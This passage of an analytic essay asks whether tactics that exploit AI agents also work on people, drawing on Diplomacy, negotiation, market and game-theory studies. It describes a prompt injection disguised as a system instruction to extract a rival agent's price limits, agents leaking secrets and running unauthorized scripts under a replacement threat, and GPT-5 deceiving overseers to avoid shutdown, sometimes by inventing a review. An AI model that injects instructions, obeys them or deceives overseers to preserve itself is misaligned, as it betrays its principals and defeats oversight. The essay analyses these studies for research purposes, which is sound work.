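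DORA was still far from equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a copy of DORA's networks to find a best response to DORA, which stayed fixed. This exploiter won 90.5% of its games, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for extra actions during play. With perfect play on both sides, a player who takes each country equally often would score 50%, so DORA's exploitability is at least 40 percentage points. The five people had not found this weakness, but the exploiter had a big advantage over them because on every turn it could look up the probability of each action DORA might choose, though not the action DORA would actually choose.

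Nobody appears to have tested the exploiter against people, so it is unknown whether it would do worse against them than against agents. Unlike the Go adversary, this exploiter started as a copy of an agent that already beat top players, and it may have kept enough of that skill to beat them too.

### DORA in the seven-player game

For the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a new DORA and compared it with three agents that had learned from human games. DipNet imitates the moves in those games. SearchBot combines this kind of imitation with a search for an equilibrium on the current turn. The third, called the human-started agent here, began with networks trained on human games and improved them through self-play.

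In each test, one agent played against six copies of another. Each player's score is its share of the win. In a draw, the players split the win in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each holds. An agent as good as its six opponents would average one-seventh, or 14.3%.

| One agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
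|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%, so DORA did very well in a group of its own kind. But one DORA among six SearchBots, which were trained on human data, scored 11.0%, somewhat below an equal share.

With SearchBot as the baseline, the asymmetry can be worked out from these scores. A DORA among six other DORAs must average 14.3%, and so must a SearchBot among six SearchBots. This gives

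asymmetry = [14.3 − 1.1] − [11.0 − 14.3] = 16.5 percentage points

This is an asymmetry of the strong form, but the second bracket uses SearchBot in place of people. SearchBot imitates human play and improves on it with search, and it may differ from people in important ways.

### Why this looks like a clash of conventions

An exploit should help whoever uses it, even when that player is alone among opponents with the weakness. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a bot that always played the best response to SearchBot's underlying imitation of human play. The bot beat that imitation both when one bot played six copies of it, scoring 69.3%, and when six bots played one copy, which scored 0.3%. Against six SearchBots, which didn't play like the imitation, one bot scored only 11.1%.

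Gray and colleagues' bot has an asymmetry of (69.3 − 52.7) − (11.1 − 14.3) = 19.8 points when measured against SearchBot, which scored 52.7% among the same six imitations. That is close to DORA's 16.5, but the bot did extremely well against the players it targeted, while DORA on its own never got an equal share from the SearchBots.

The human-started agent scored 3.2% when it played alone against six DORAs, and DORA scored 2.2% alone against six human-started agents. Since each did badly as the only one of its kind, neither can simply have been the better player. By contrast, the human-started agent beat SearchBot in both arrangements. It scored 36.3% alone against six SearchBots, while SearchBot scored only 0.5% alone against six human-started agents. We would expect this result if both agents had kept human conventions and one of them played better.

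Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a second DORA by the same method from a different random start. One copy of the original playing with six copies of the second scored 7.5%, and one copy of the second playing with six originals scored 3.2%. A targeted exploit is an unlikely explanation, because the two had the same design and kind of training, and neither had trained against the other.

In Diplomacy, such a clash could happen when two players would both benefit from attacking a third. One has to attack and the other has to support, and the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. Either division of roles works, and agents that have trained together will have settled on one. An outsider who expects the opposite division will support an attack that never comes. Six copies of the same agent can cooperate with each other while the outsider gets no help, which would explain scores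 as low as 1% or 2%.

Longer training also made the human-started agent do worse against agents trained on human data. Its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. Getting better at the game should have raised the score, so the agent was probably drifting away from human conventions.

Conventions don't explain everything. An early version of the agent, trained from scratch without the search for new actions, scored 3.5% among six SearchBots. Brief further training with that search raised its score to 8.0%, so some of the original shortfall was probably due to weak play. DORA's networks may also misjudge positions that rarely come up in games among DORAs, which would make an outsider do badly in both arrangements even without any conventions. The scores can't distinguish this from a clash of conventions, but the exact matching of support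 orders makes some clash very likely.

### DORA among people

These seven-player tests included only agents, which at best imitated people, but Bakhtin and colleagues later entered a retrained DORA in a tournament with people. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. DORA scored 13% over 50 games, with a standard error of 3 points, and ranked 32nd among the 43 participants who had played at least five games. Two agents whose training was tied to human play scored 26% and 27%.

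DORA was therefore about average among people, and the margin of error easily includes an equal share of 14.3%. Its result was poor only compared with what other agents achieved. SearchBot had scored 26.6% in 116 games against people on webDiplomacy, according to Gray and colleagues. Using the two human scores in the second bracket of the formula raises the asymmetry from 16.5 to about 27 points. But the scores come from different groups of people, and the tournament limited each turn to five minutes. The retrained DORA was also not the agent that had faced SearchBot in the earlier tests. In a mixed population of agents, it scored 13% to SearchBot's 7%, so it's far from certain that SearchBot would have done twice as well in the same tournament.

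Three Diplomacy experts reviewed games by each agent in the tournament without knowing which agent was which. One thought that DORA tried to cooperate but misjudged what people would probably do. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack. Another expert said DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. These comments fit an agent that had learned what to expect by playing copies of itself. But the experts also criticised its openings and defence, and one noted that it made "easily avoidable blunders even when working alone", which a difference in conventions would not explain.

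## Do language-model agents fall for things that people do not?

Unlike DORA, which learned only by playing copies of itself, agents built on large language models learn first from human writing, so they pick up many human conventions before they deal with another agent. But they process messages differently from people, which may make them fall for tricks that a person would recognize.

One entry in a 2025 negotiation competition used a trick to make other agents reveal their private limits, but nobody tried it on people. In most research on bargaining between agents, people wrote the instructions, owned the goods or judged the results, but the counterparty was always an agent. Any claim that the same tactics would fail against people is therefore an inference.

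### Why a message can act as an instruction

A language model reads everything as one sequence of text. For a buying agent, the sequence starts with its owner's instructions, such as what to buy and how much to spend, followed by the seller's messages and the agent's replies. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to prioritize the owner's instructions. But training does not guarantee this, and a message worded like an instruction can sometimes override the owner's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A human buyer is harder to confuse this way because the employer who sets the budget and the seller who names a price are different people.

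Developers also train models to do as they are asked, and a model may carry this over to requests from the other side. A seller may be able to learn the buyer's budget just by asking the buyer's agent for it.

Agents that run on the same model also share its faults, so a trick that fools one will probably fool most of the others, unless their owners' instructions happen to prevent it. People vary, and a trick that fools one shopper may fail on the next hundred. The poker exploit worked on both S1399 and S1239, two versions of one program, for much the same reason.

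### The negotiation competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people from over 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. In the preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain if each conceded on the issues that mattered less to it. Every agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, once in each role, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

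Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on the value they won for themselves, the total value they created with the other side, the impression they left, and how few messages they needed. An agent that failed to reach a deal got nothing in the negotiations over the table or chair, and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contract negotiations.

No people negotiated in the competition. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which Vaccaro and colleagues chose partly because it followed complex instructions closely. They also put a passage before each entry telling the model to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the advice that followed. These choices suited a contest between sets of instructions, but they may have made the agents unusually easy to instruct, including by their opponents.

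Participants could practise by having their own agents negotiate with each other. Since all the entries ran on the same model, a trick that worked in these practice negotiations was likely to work in the competition too. The Go adversary had a similar advantage, because it trained against a frozen copy of the program it would later face.

### An instruction in disguise

An entry called Inject+Voss exploited this setup by sending the other agent a message, disguised as a system instruction, that asked what offers it planned to make. If the agent later made a worse offer than those it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept that, a question that the negotiation author Chris Voss recommends.

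Inject+Voss was one of the best entries at claiming value for itself. But it ranked in the bottom 12% in the other agents' ratings of the impression it left, which hurt its overall score.

Nobody knows how much of the agent's success came from the disguised instruction, because Vaccaro and colleagues don't report a comparison with the same agent without it. The Voss question, which people also use on each other, may have helped too. The asymmetry formula therefore has no reliable figure for the gain against agents, and it has no figure at all for the gain against people because no person received the message.

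Vaccaro and colleagues nonetheless write that tactics like this would not succeed against people. In *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release from MIT Sloan, the business school where most of the team worked, Vaccaro says more generally that different things work against AI agents and against people. Walsh is a little more careful in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, writing that people "would likely recognize the request as inappropriate".

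They are probably right about the exact message that Inject+Voss sent, which would look odd to someone haggling over a chair. But fraudsters do get people's passwords by pretending to be a bank or an employer's IT department, and a negotiator might well disclose a price limit to someone posing as the trading site's staff. The size of the asymmetry therefore depends on what counts as the same tactic. The strong form seems likely if the wording has to stay the same, but if the trickster may adapt the disguise to the victim, people might fall for it quite often, and the asymmetry could be weak or even zero.

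The result is also weak evidence of how often current models would fall for the trick. The competition took place in February 2025, and GPT-4o-mini was far from the strongest model even then.

The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions that made the agent prepare before each negotiation by working out its goals, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. Human negotiators get the same advice but rarely follow it so thoroughly, and certainly not in nearly 400 negotiations. Good preparation ought to help against people too, so NegoMate seems to have won by negotiating well rather than by exploiting a particular weakness.

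### Warmth also paid

Warm agents did better, though many participants had expected ruthless ones to win. Vaccaro and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4.5, to score each entry's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and dominance (assertiveness). One author separately rated a fifth of the entries, and those ratings agreed well with the model's.

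Warm agents claimed more value for themselves, created more value with the other side and left a better impression. They did this by reaching more deals. In contract negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but reached one less often. For example, an agent called The Art of the Deal was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents routinely walked away from it. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, was told to build rapport like a therapist and then use what it had learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well on both counts.

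The participants seem to have drawn the opposite lesson. After seeing the preliminary results, they made their agents less warm and more dominant on average.

These are correlations, since nobody assigned warmth at random, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written otherwise better ones. But the pattern fits what negotiation researchers have long said, that warmth builds trust and makes people more willing to share information, though its effect on simple haggling over price remains disputed. If warmth helps about as much with people as with agents, its asymmetry is near zero, even though it was one of the most successful strategies in a competition among agents.

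Vaccaro and colleagues compared agents with people in one respect, their satisfaction with a negotiation. They took transcripts of earlier negotiations, some between two people and some between a person and an AI, in which people had rated how satisfied they were. A model then took each person's role and gave its own rating. Across 228 cases, the correlation was 0.58, so the model's ratings account for about a third of the variation in the human ones. Vaccaro and colleagues take this as a sign that their findings would carry over to people. The result supports using agents to predict roughly how satisfied people would be. But warm agents did better because they reached more deals, and the comparison doesn't test whether people would agree to more deals with them.

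### Weaker agents and worse deals

An agent can also lose money just because the other side has a better agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models buy from and sell to each other, with no human buyers or sellers. They used 50 real products, drawn from electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale price to 20% above the retail price.

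To measure the cost of a weak agent, Zhu and colleagues compared negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with negotiations in which a weaker model replaced one copy. The table gives some of the results, with discounts measured from the retail price.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
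| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

*The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more and that sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. The 14% is actually the fall in the price sellers received. Sellers still had to pay the wholesale cost, so their profit must have fallen by a larger percentage.

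These losses are not evidence of a weakness unique to agents. DeepSeek-R1 bargained better than GPT-3.5, and a better bargainer should get more from any weak opponent. DeepSeek-R1 might have got just as good a price from an inexperienced human seller.

Another of Zhu and colleagues' findings looks more like an exploit. Some sellers asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers told them, despite instructions not to reveal the budget unless necessary. If the budget was above the retail price, the seller sometimes then asked for more than retail, and the buyer accepted without objecting. A person who could see the retail price would probably refuse, but the study had no human buyers to confirm this. The two DeepSeek models and the three newest OpenAI models in the test never paid more than retail, so even in 2025 only weaker models had this fault.

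Buyers with more money also bargained less. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of this gap may arise simply because a buyer who can't afford the retail price has to get a discount or go without. But Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with large budgets tended to accept a price as soon as they could afford it.

### A market with real goods

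Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded people's real belongings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then did all the trading on the office messaging system, without asking the employees to approve anything. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

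That was one of four versions of the market that Anthropic ran at the same time. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Because the assignment was random, differences in results should reflect the models and not the employees.

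Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. When Anthropic compared sales of the same item across the four markets, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was only $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The owners hardly noticed the difference between the models, and rated the deals each one made as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. The owners saw only the outcome and never faced the tactics used on their agents, so their not complaining about a tactic is poor evidence that it would work on them directly.

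In Anthropic's Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to whether an item sold or to its price, once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers also asking for more. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, by contrast, dominant agents got better terms. In a 2026 tournament, five leading models played each other as buyers and sellers in 15,000 simulated negotiations, and aggressive opening offers followed by measured concessions worked best. Project Deal was much smaller and used different models, and its agents were trading on behalf of colleagues, some of whom had asked them to be nice. A tactic's gain against agents evidently depends on which agents and which setting the tester chooses, and in all three cases the gain against people is unknown.

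### Secrets on a message board

Agents can also trade information for help. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a test in which cheap AI coding models were stuck on a task and could look for help on a message board. The agents gave away a secret in 2% of 43 runs on an ordinary help board, and in 15% of 181 runs on a board where other agents set conditions for helping.

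The 2% is a single run, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 12%. Even so, if the type of board made no difference, a gap this large in this direction would occur less than 2% of the time.

The test doesn't show whether agents are especially trusting of other agents, because the second board changed the terms on which help was available. A person who set the same conditions might have got the secret just as often. To find out, a tester would have to keep the conditions the same and change only whether a person or an agent appeared to be setting them.

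The test also does not show that people would have kept the secret. Programmers stuck on the same task might well share a password with a stranger who offered to fix their problem. In the asymmetry formula, the tactic is to make help conditional and the baseline is the ordinary board, so the gain against agents is 15 − 2 = 13 percentage points. Measuring the gain against people would require showing the same two boards to human programmers who were stuck on the same task.

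The agents also ran untrusted scripts twice as often when they were told that they would be replaced if they failed. That effect came from the agents' own situation, and a person who feared losing a job might also take more risks.

Agents seem to leak private information more often in longer exchanges with other agents. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, simulated a month on a social network where thousands of agents talked to each other. The agents violated privacy more often in these exchanges than in single-message tests. But people also reveal things they didn't mean to in long conversations, and the simulation included no people for comparison.

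Agents may also copy each other's bad behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a cyberattack by a group of agents, some of which reasoned that they should continue because their peers had already begun. The foundation cautions that agents probably found the group's message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have given them an excuse more than a motive. People also follow the crowd, so this incident doesn't reveal a weakness peculiar to agents.

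### Do models lie more to other models?

An agent may also behave differently depending on whether it believes it is dealing with a person. In one experiment, GPT-5 played Alex, an AI team leader at a fictional analytics firm. Alex had wrongly dismissed a warning, which led to a failure, and had to report what went wrong. An honest report might get Alex shut down or given less to do. The overseer was either a person or another AI, and GPT-5 could tell that the overseer would believe the report and act on it immediately.

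GPT-5 deceived the AI overseer in 94% of runs and the human overseer in 56%. The experimenter then kept the AI overseer and added a senior director, who told Alex about the review but took no part in it.

| Overseer | Director | Runs in which GPT-5 deceived the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 56% |
| AI | None | 94% |
| AI | Human | 58% |
| AI | AI | 90% |

With a human director, GPT-5 lied at almost the same rate as it did to a human overseer, even though the same kind of AI still read the report. So GPT-5 probably didn't lie more to the AI overseer just because it wrote to the AI in a different style or thought the AI was easier to fool. The experimenter's explanation is that GPT-5 was more honest when a person seemed to have a stake in the process. When GPT-5 lied to a human overseer, it only left out its mistake or glossed over it, but about half of its lies to the AI overseer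 went further, for example by inventing a review that never happened.

A second scenario, in which Alex could inflate its team's performance figures, produced a similar pattern. But both scenarios involved an AI protecting itself, and only GPT-5 gave usable results. Newer Claude and GPT models too often recognised they were being tested, and an older Claude model lied in at least 95% of runs regardless of who was overseeing it.

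No person took part in this experiment either. The "human" overseer was only a description in the text that GPT-5 read. The overseer's trust was also part of that text, so every lie would have worked. The results therefore show how the label affects GPT-5's willingness to lie, but not whether agents or people are easier to deceive.

The finding still matters for measuring asymmetry, because the formula assumes that the agent uses the same strategy s against both agents and people. Suppose an agent bluffs when it bargains with other agents but is mostly honest with people. It might earn less from people even if they would have believed every bluff. A tester who compared the two results could wrongly conclude that people are better at resisting bluffs, when the agent had just bluffed them less often.

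### Has anyone tried the same trick on both?

Some other studies of bargaining by language models did include people. In *PieArena* (2026), agents negotiated business-school cases with people as well as with each other. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four models, and *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several models under identical conditions. These studies compare how people and models bargain in general, rather than testing whether a trick that has worked on agents also works on people.

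*LLM Rationalis?* found that models tend to make offers at the extremes of the range in which a deal is possible, however strong or weak their bargaining position, while people adjust their offers to the situation. This suggests that a counterparty could try using a model's offers to judge where that range ends, but might learn much less from a person's.

No published experiment seems to have tried a disguised instruction, a request for the budget or an offer of conditional help on both agents and people, with a baseline for each. The rock-paper-scissors bots are the closest match, but separate studies tested them against people and against models, and the bots exploited habits in how their opponents chose moves, without using messages or instructions.

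## Do people and agents respond differently to the same opponent?

A rock-paper-scissors bot that follows a written rule plays the same way against everyone. If people and agents get different results against it, the difference must come from the players or the conditions they play under. Wang and colleagues (not the team that attacked KataGo) compared how people and four language models played against 15 such bots.

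Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time. The four simplest based each move on one previous move, either their own or the opponent's. Two harder bots based each move on their own last move and whether it had won, lost or tied. A player who counts what the bot does next has to track three situations for the simple bots, nine for these two, and 27 for the hardest of the seven.

The three strongest models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) beat the two bots with nine situations, while people did little better than chance against them. Neither people nor models beat the hardest bot. When people did learn to beat a bot, they eventually won about as often as the strong models but took longer to reach that level.

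The other eight bots looked for patterns in their opponent's play, predicted the next move and played whatever would beat it. People won less than a third of their rounds against the two hardest of these bots, and would have done better by choosing at random. The three strong models won slightly more than a third.

Any opponent wins an average of a third of its rounds against random play. People won less often than that against the two hardest bots, while the strong models won slightly more often, so the bots did better than random play only against people. This is a negative asymmetry, and the effect changes direction between the two groups, as in the strong form.

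The models had a big advantage because they saw a full list of the earlier rounds before every move, whereas people saw each result only as it happened and had to remember it. People had a smaller advantage because the experimenters told them that each bot's strategy was fixed, which the models' instructions didn't mention. Giving people a written record might close much of the gap, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

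Wang and colleagues looked for short programs that predict each player's moves. The best simple program for people counted only how often the bot had played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also counted which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 looked two moves back. They conclude that the strong models keep a more detailed picture of their opponent than people do. That is probably right, but it doesn't show whether people reason less deeply or just can't remember 300 rounds.

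Whether a bot does better against models or against people may also change from one year to the next. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fan and colleagues in which GPT-4 did worse than people against simple bots over ten rounds.

### Similar totals by different routes

Players can also earn about the same while playing differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, three players traded coloured chips. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the other two decided whether to accept. The 216 human participants kept whatever value they gained.

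In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest total gain possible from trading, and GPT-4o, the better of the two main language models, achieved 62%. But GPT-4o proposed cautious trades that left a lot for the other side, and other copies of the model usually accepted them. People proposed trades that looked fairer, but other people rejected them more often. A program written specially for this game proposed trades that strongly favoured itself. Other copies of the program rejected many of these trades, but it still achieved between 74% and 80% across the versions of the game.

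People bargained only with people, and each kind of agent bargained only with its own kind. We therefore can't tell whether GPT-4o's proposals succeeded because they were generous or because GPT-4o accepts almost anything.

The specially written program might do much worse among people. It assumes that players accept any trade that leaves them better off and reject all others. After each reply, it rules out every private value that would have led to a different reply. If a person turned down a profitable trade because it seemed unfair, the program would rule out that person's true value and plan the rest of the game using wrong ones. Copies of the program never refuse profitable trades, so having them play each other would not reveal the problem. A strategy could plausibly work on agents and fail on people in this way, but nobody has measured this in this game.

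### Markets with people, algorithms or both

Some pricing experiments mix people and agents. They test whether pricing algorithms will learn tacit collusion, which means keeping prices high without an agreement. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) uses markets with two or three firms and 60 simulated customers, each willing to pay up to 4 for one unit. The cheapest firm makes all the sales, and firms that tie for cheapest share them.

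Two firms that both charge 4 earn 120 each per round. If one drops its price to 3, it earns 180 and the other earns nothing. Competition should push the price down to 1, where each earns only 30. The firms can keep prices high only if each expects undercutting to cost it more in later rounds than it gains now.

Werner's algorithms used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation. It tries out prices and updates the table based on what it earns. The algorithms learned by competing with each other, and Werner then turned off their learning and had them play against people.

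| Market | Prices compared with the same market with only people |
|---|---|
| Two firms, one algorithm | About the same |
| Two firms, both algorithms | Higher |
| Three firms, one algorithm | Lower |
| Three firms, mostly or all algorithms | Sometimes higher, especially if the people are inexperienced |

We can fill in all four terms of the asymmetry formula from the two-firm markets if we use prices in place of payoffs and human pricing as the baseline. Replacing a person with an algorithm raised the price when the other firm was an algorithm, but made little difference when the other firm was a person. This matches the strong form. The algorithm's owner might not see the same pattern in profits, because two firms in the same market can earn very different amounts.

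The most successful algorithms had learned to "win-stay, lose-shift", which means keeping a price that worked well last round and changing one that didn't. Suppose there are only two prices, high and low. If two copies of this strategy end up in a price war, both do badly, so both switch back to the high price, which ends the war. But if a person always charges the low price, the algorithm returns to the high price every second round, and the person can take all its customers each time.

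High prices between two algorithms are therefore closer to a convention than to an exploit. Both firms gain at their customers' expense, and a person who recognised the pattern could join in. In practice, Werner's participants used many strategies against the algorithms, and the results varied greatly between markets.

Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, tested an algorithm designed to cooperate. Each market had three firms and two possible prices. The algorithm started with the high price, then charged it with a probability equal to the share of its rivals who had done so in the previous round. Prices were significantly higher in markets with one such algorithm and two people than in markets with three people, whereas one of Werner's algorithms in a three-firm market had lowered prices.

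The difference may come from what the algorithms had learned or from the markets, since Werner's firms could choose among six prices. In Normann and Sternberg's markets, the firm with the algorithm also earned less than its rivals. This is probably because the algorithm still charged the high price half the time after one rival undercut it, and a firm that charges more than a rival sells nothing.

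Letting people decide when to use an algorithm may also undo its collusion. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could either hand their pricing to a self-learning algorithm or take its advice and overrule it. Prices were lower in both cases than when people set them unaided, even though such algorithms can collude. Werner cites field evidence from Assad and colleagues, who found that German petrol stations' margins rose in local markets once all the competing stations had adopted algorithms.

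### What people expect of a machine

When people behave differently towards an agent than towards a person, they may be reacting to what the agent does or to what they believe it is. Normann and Sternberg separated the two by running markets with and without an algorithm. In each case, they told some participants whether an algorithm was present and told the others only that there was a 50% chance of one.

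The uninformed participants had the same information whether or not they faced the algorithm, so any difference between their markets had to come from what the algorithm did. Among participants who faced the algorithm, prices did not differ significantly between those who knew about it and those who didn't, although participants tended to associate cooperation with people.

Other experiments have found that people behave differently when they believe algorithms are involved. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, studied a laboratory asset market in which prices often rise far above what the asset is worth. These bubbles were clearly smaller when human traders expected algorithms to be trading too.

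*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) used a guessing game in which three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone expected an average of 50, they would all choose about 33, but then 22 would be better, and so on down to zero, the equilibrium. People rarely choose zero because they don't expect others to reason that far.

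The 72 students in the experiment chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero was 4.2% against students and 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

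The students were wrong about the models in the experiment, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which both chose 50. But the mistake didn't reduce their earnings, because when two players choose 50, any lower number from the third player wins. A student who chose zero, for example, would make the target about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. A belief can therefore visibly change how people play without changing what they earn.

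The effect on the students' choices is also uncertain. They always played against each other before playing against the models, so they may have chosen lower numbers later because they had thought about the game for longer. In one of the four sessions, the relevant game against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference between the averages falls from 6 to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant.

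### Bargaining with a person or an AI

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people in Osaka bargained over 100 points for ten rounds. Player 1 makes an offer, Player 2 can reject it and make a counteroffer, and Player 1 can reject that and make a final offer. Each rejection cuts the value of Player 1's points by 40% and Player 2's by 60%.

If both players cared only about points, Player 1 would open by offering Player 2 just 16. Player 1 could demand everything in the last stage, which would be worth 60 to Player 1 in the middle stage. Player 2 would have to offer that 60 in the middle stage and keep 40, which is worth only 16 to Player 2 at the start. Almost nobody offered so little. GPT-5.4, which played the AI side, didn't either. It opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 games.

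A third of the participants bargained with other people and a third with GPT-5.4. The rest also bargained with GPT-5.4, but were paid for their own points only half the time. The other half, they were paid for the points that an AI in the same role had earned against another participant, so the AI's earnings could go to a person.

| Opponent | Average first offer by people | Offers below 50 that people accepted |
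|---|---|---|
| Person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| AI | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| AI whose earnings might go to a person | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People offered the AI 3.5 points less than they offered each other. The AI was no more willing than people to accept low offers, but it made more generous counteroffers, which made it less risky to start low. Offers fell over the ten rounds at a similar rate in all three groups, so learning about the AI probably doesn't explain the gap. Fu and colleagues think people cared less about being fair to a machine.

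People who moved first earned an average of 56.3 points against the AI and 51.4 against other people. This gap of about 5 points includes the effects of both the AI's actual replies and people's beliefs about it, so it doesn't measure the effect of belief alone.

The payment rule had no clear effect on the average offer but made people much more willing to accept offers. Fu and colleagues suggest that people were reluctant to reject an unfair offer if doing so might hurt another participant. However, they had told participants only that a participant's own payment might depend on the AI's earnings, not that the AI's points might go to someone else. Some people may have thought they could receive their opponent's points, which would have given them a selfish reason to accept. When asked afterwards, most participants seemed to understand the rule, but many said it hadn't strongly affected their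 decisions.

Each group also had only 26 people, and each person made several decisions. The main test of the difference in acceptance treated those decisions as independent, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative program

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, found that people were equally likely to cooperate with a person and with an artificial agent when they played once, but cooperated less with the agent when they played repeatedly.

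Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also asked participants what they expected the other player to do. People who expected cooperation were more likely to defect if the other player was an agent, even though the agent was acting for a person. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because these people expected the agents to cooperate. Deroy (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, reported the same pattern across nine experiments, in which people trusted AI partners but were less willing to cooperate with them.

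The pattern isn't universal. In two classic games, participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, while participants in Japan treated both alike. But the bargainers in Osaka offered less to an AI than to a person, so country alone doesn't explain the difference.

An agent's behaviour can also overcome the effect. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of participants cooperated with a partner that promised to cooperate and kept its word, whether the partner was a person or an AI. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played with language-model agents that were selfish, cooperative or fair. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate as much as they did with other people, even though these agents sometimes broke their promises. People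 may exploit an agent that always cooperates, even if it works well with other agents.

The effect may also disappear when people are unsure whether an AI is making the decisions. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports on research in which people showed less trust and fairness when they knew an AI was deciding, but behaved normally when they weren't sure.

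### How a belief can fake or hide an asymmetry

A gap of 3.5 points in a bargaining game is tiny compared with the Go result, where the adversary beat KataGo almost every time but lost to ordinary amateurs. No plausible belief about machines could explain a difference that large. But many bargaining tactics gain only a few points, so a 3.5-point effect of such beliefs could easily be mistaken for a difference in how well a tactic works on agents and on people.

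Suppose an agent has a tactic that raises the other side's first offer by 3 points, whether the offer comes from an agent or a person, so the true asymmetry is zero. Going by the Osaka averages, people who know that they face an AI would offer 38.2 without the tactic and 41.2 with it. If a tester instead took the human baseline from games between people, where the average offer is 41.7, the tactic would seem to lower people's offers by half a point while raising agents' offers by 3. The entire apparent strong-form asymmetry of 3.5 points would come from people knowing that they face an AI.

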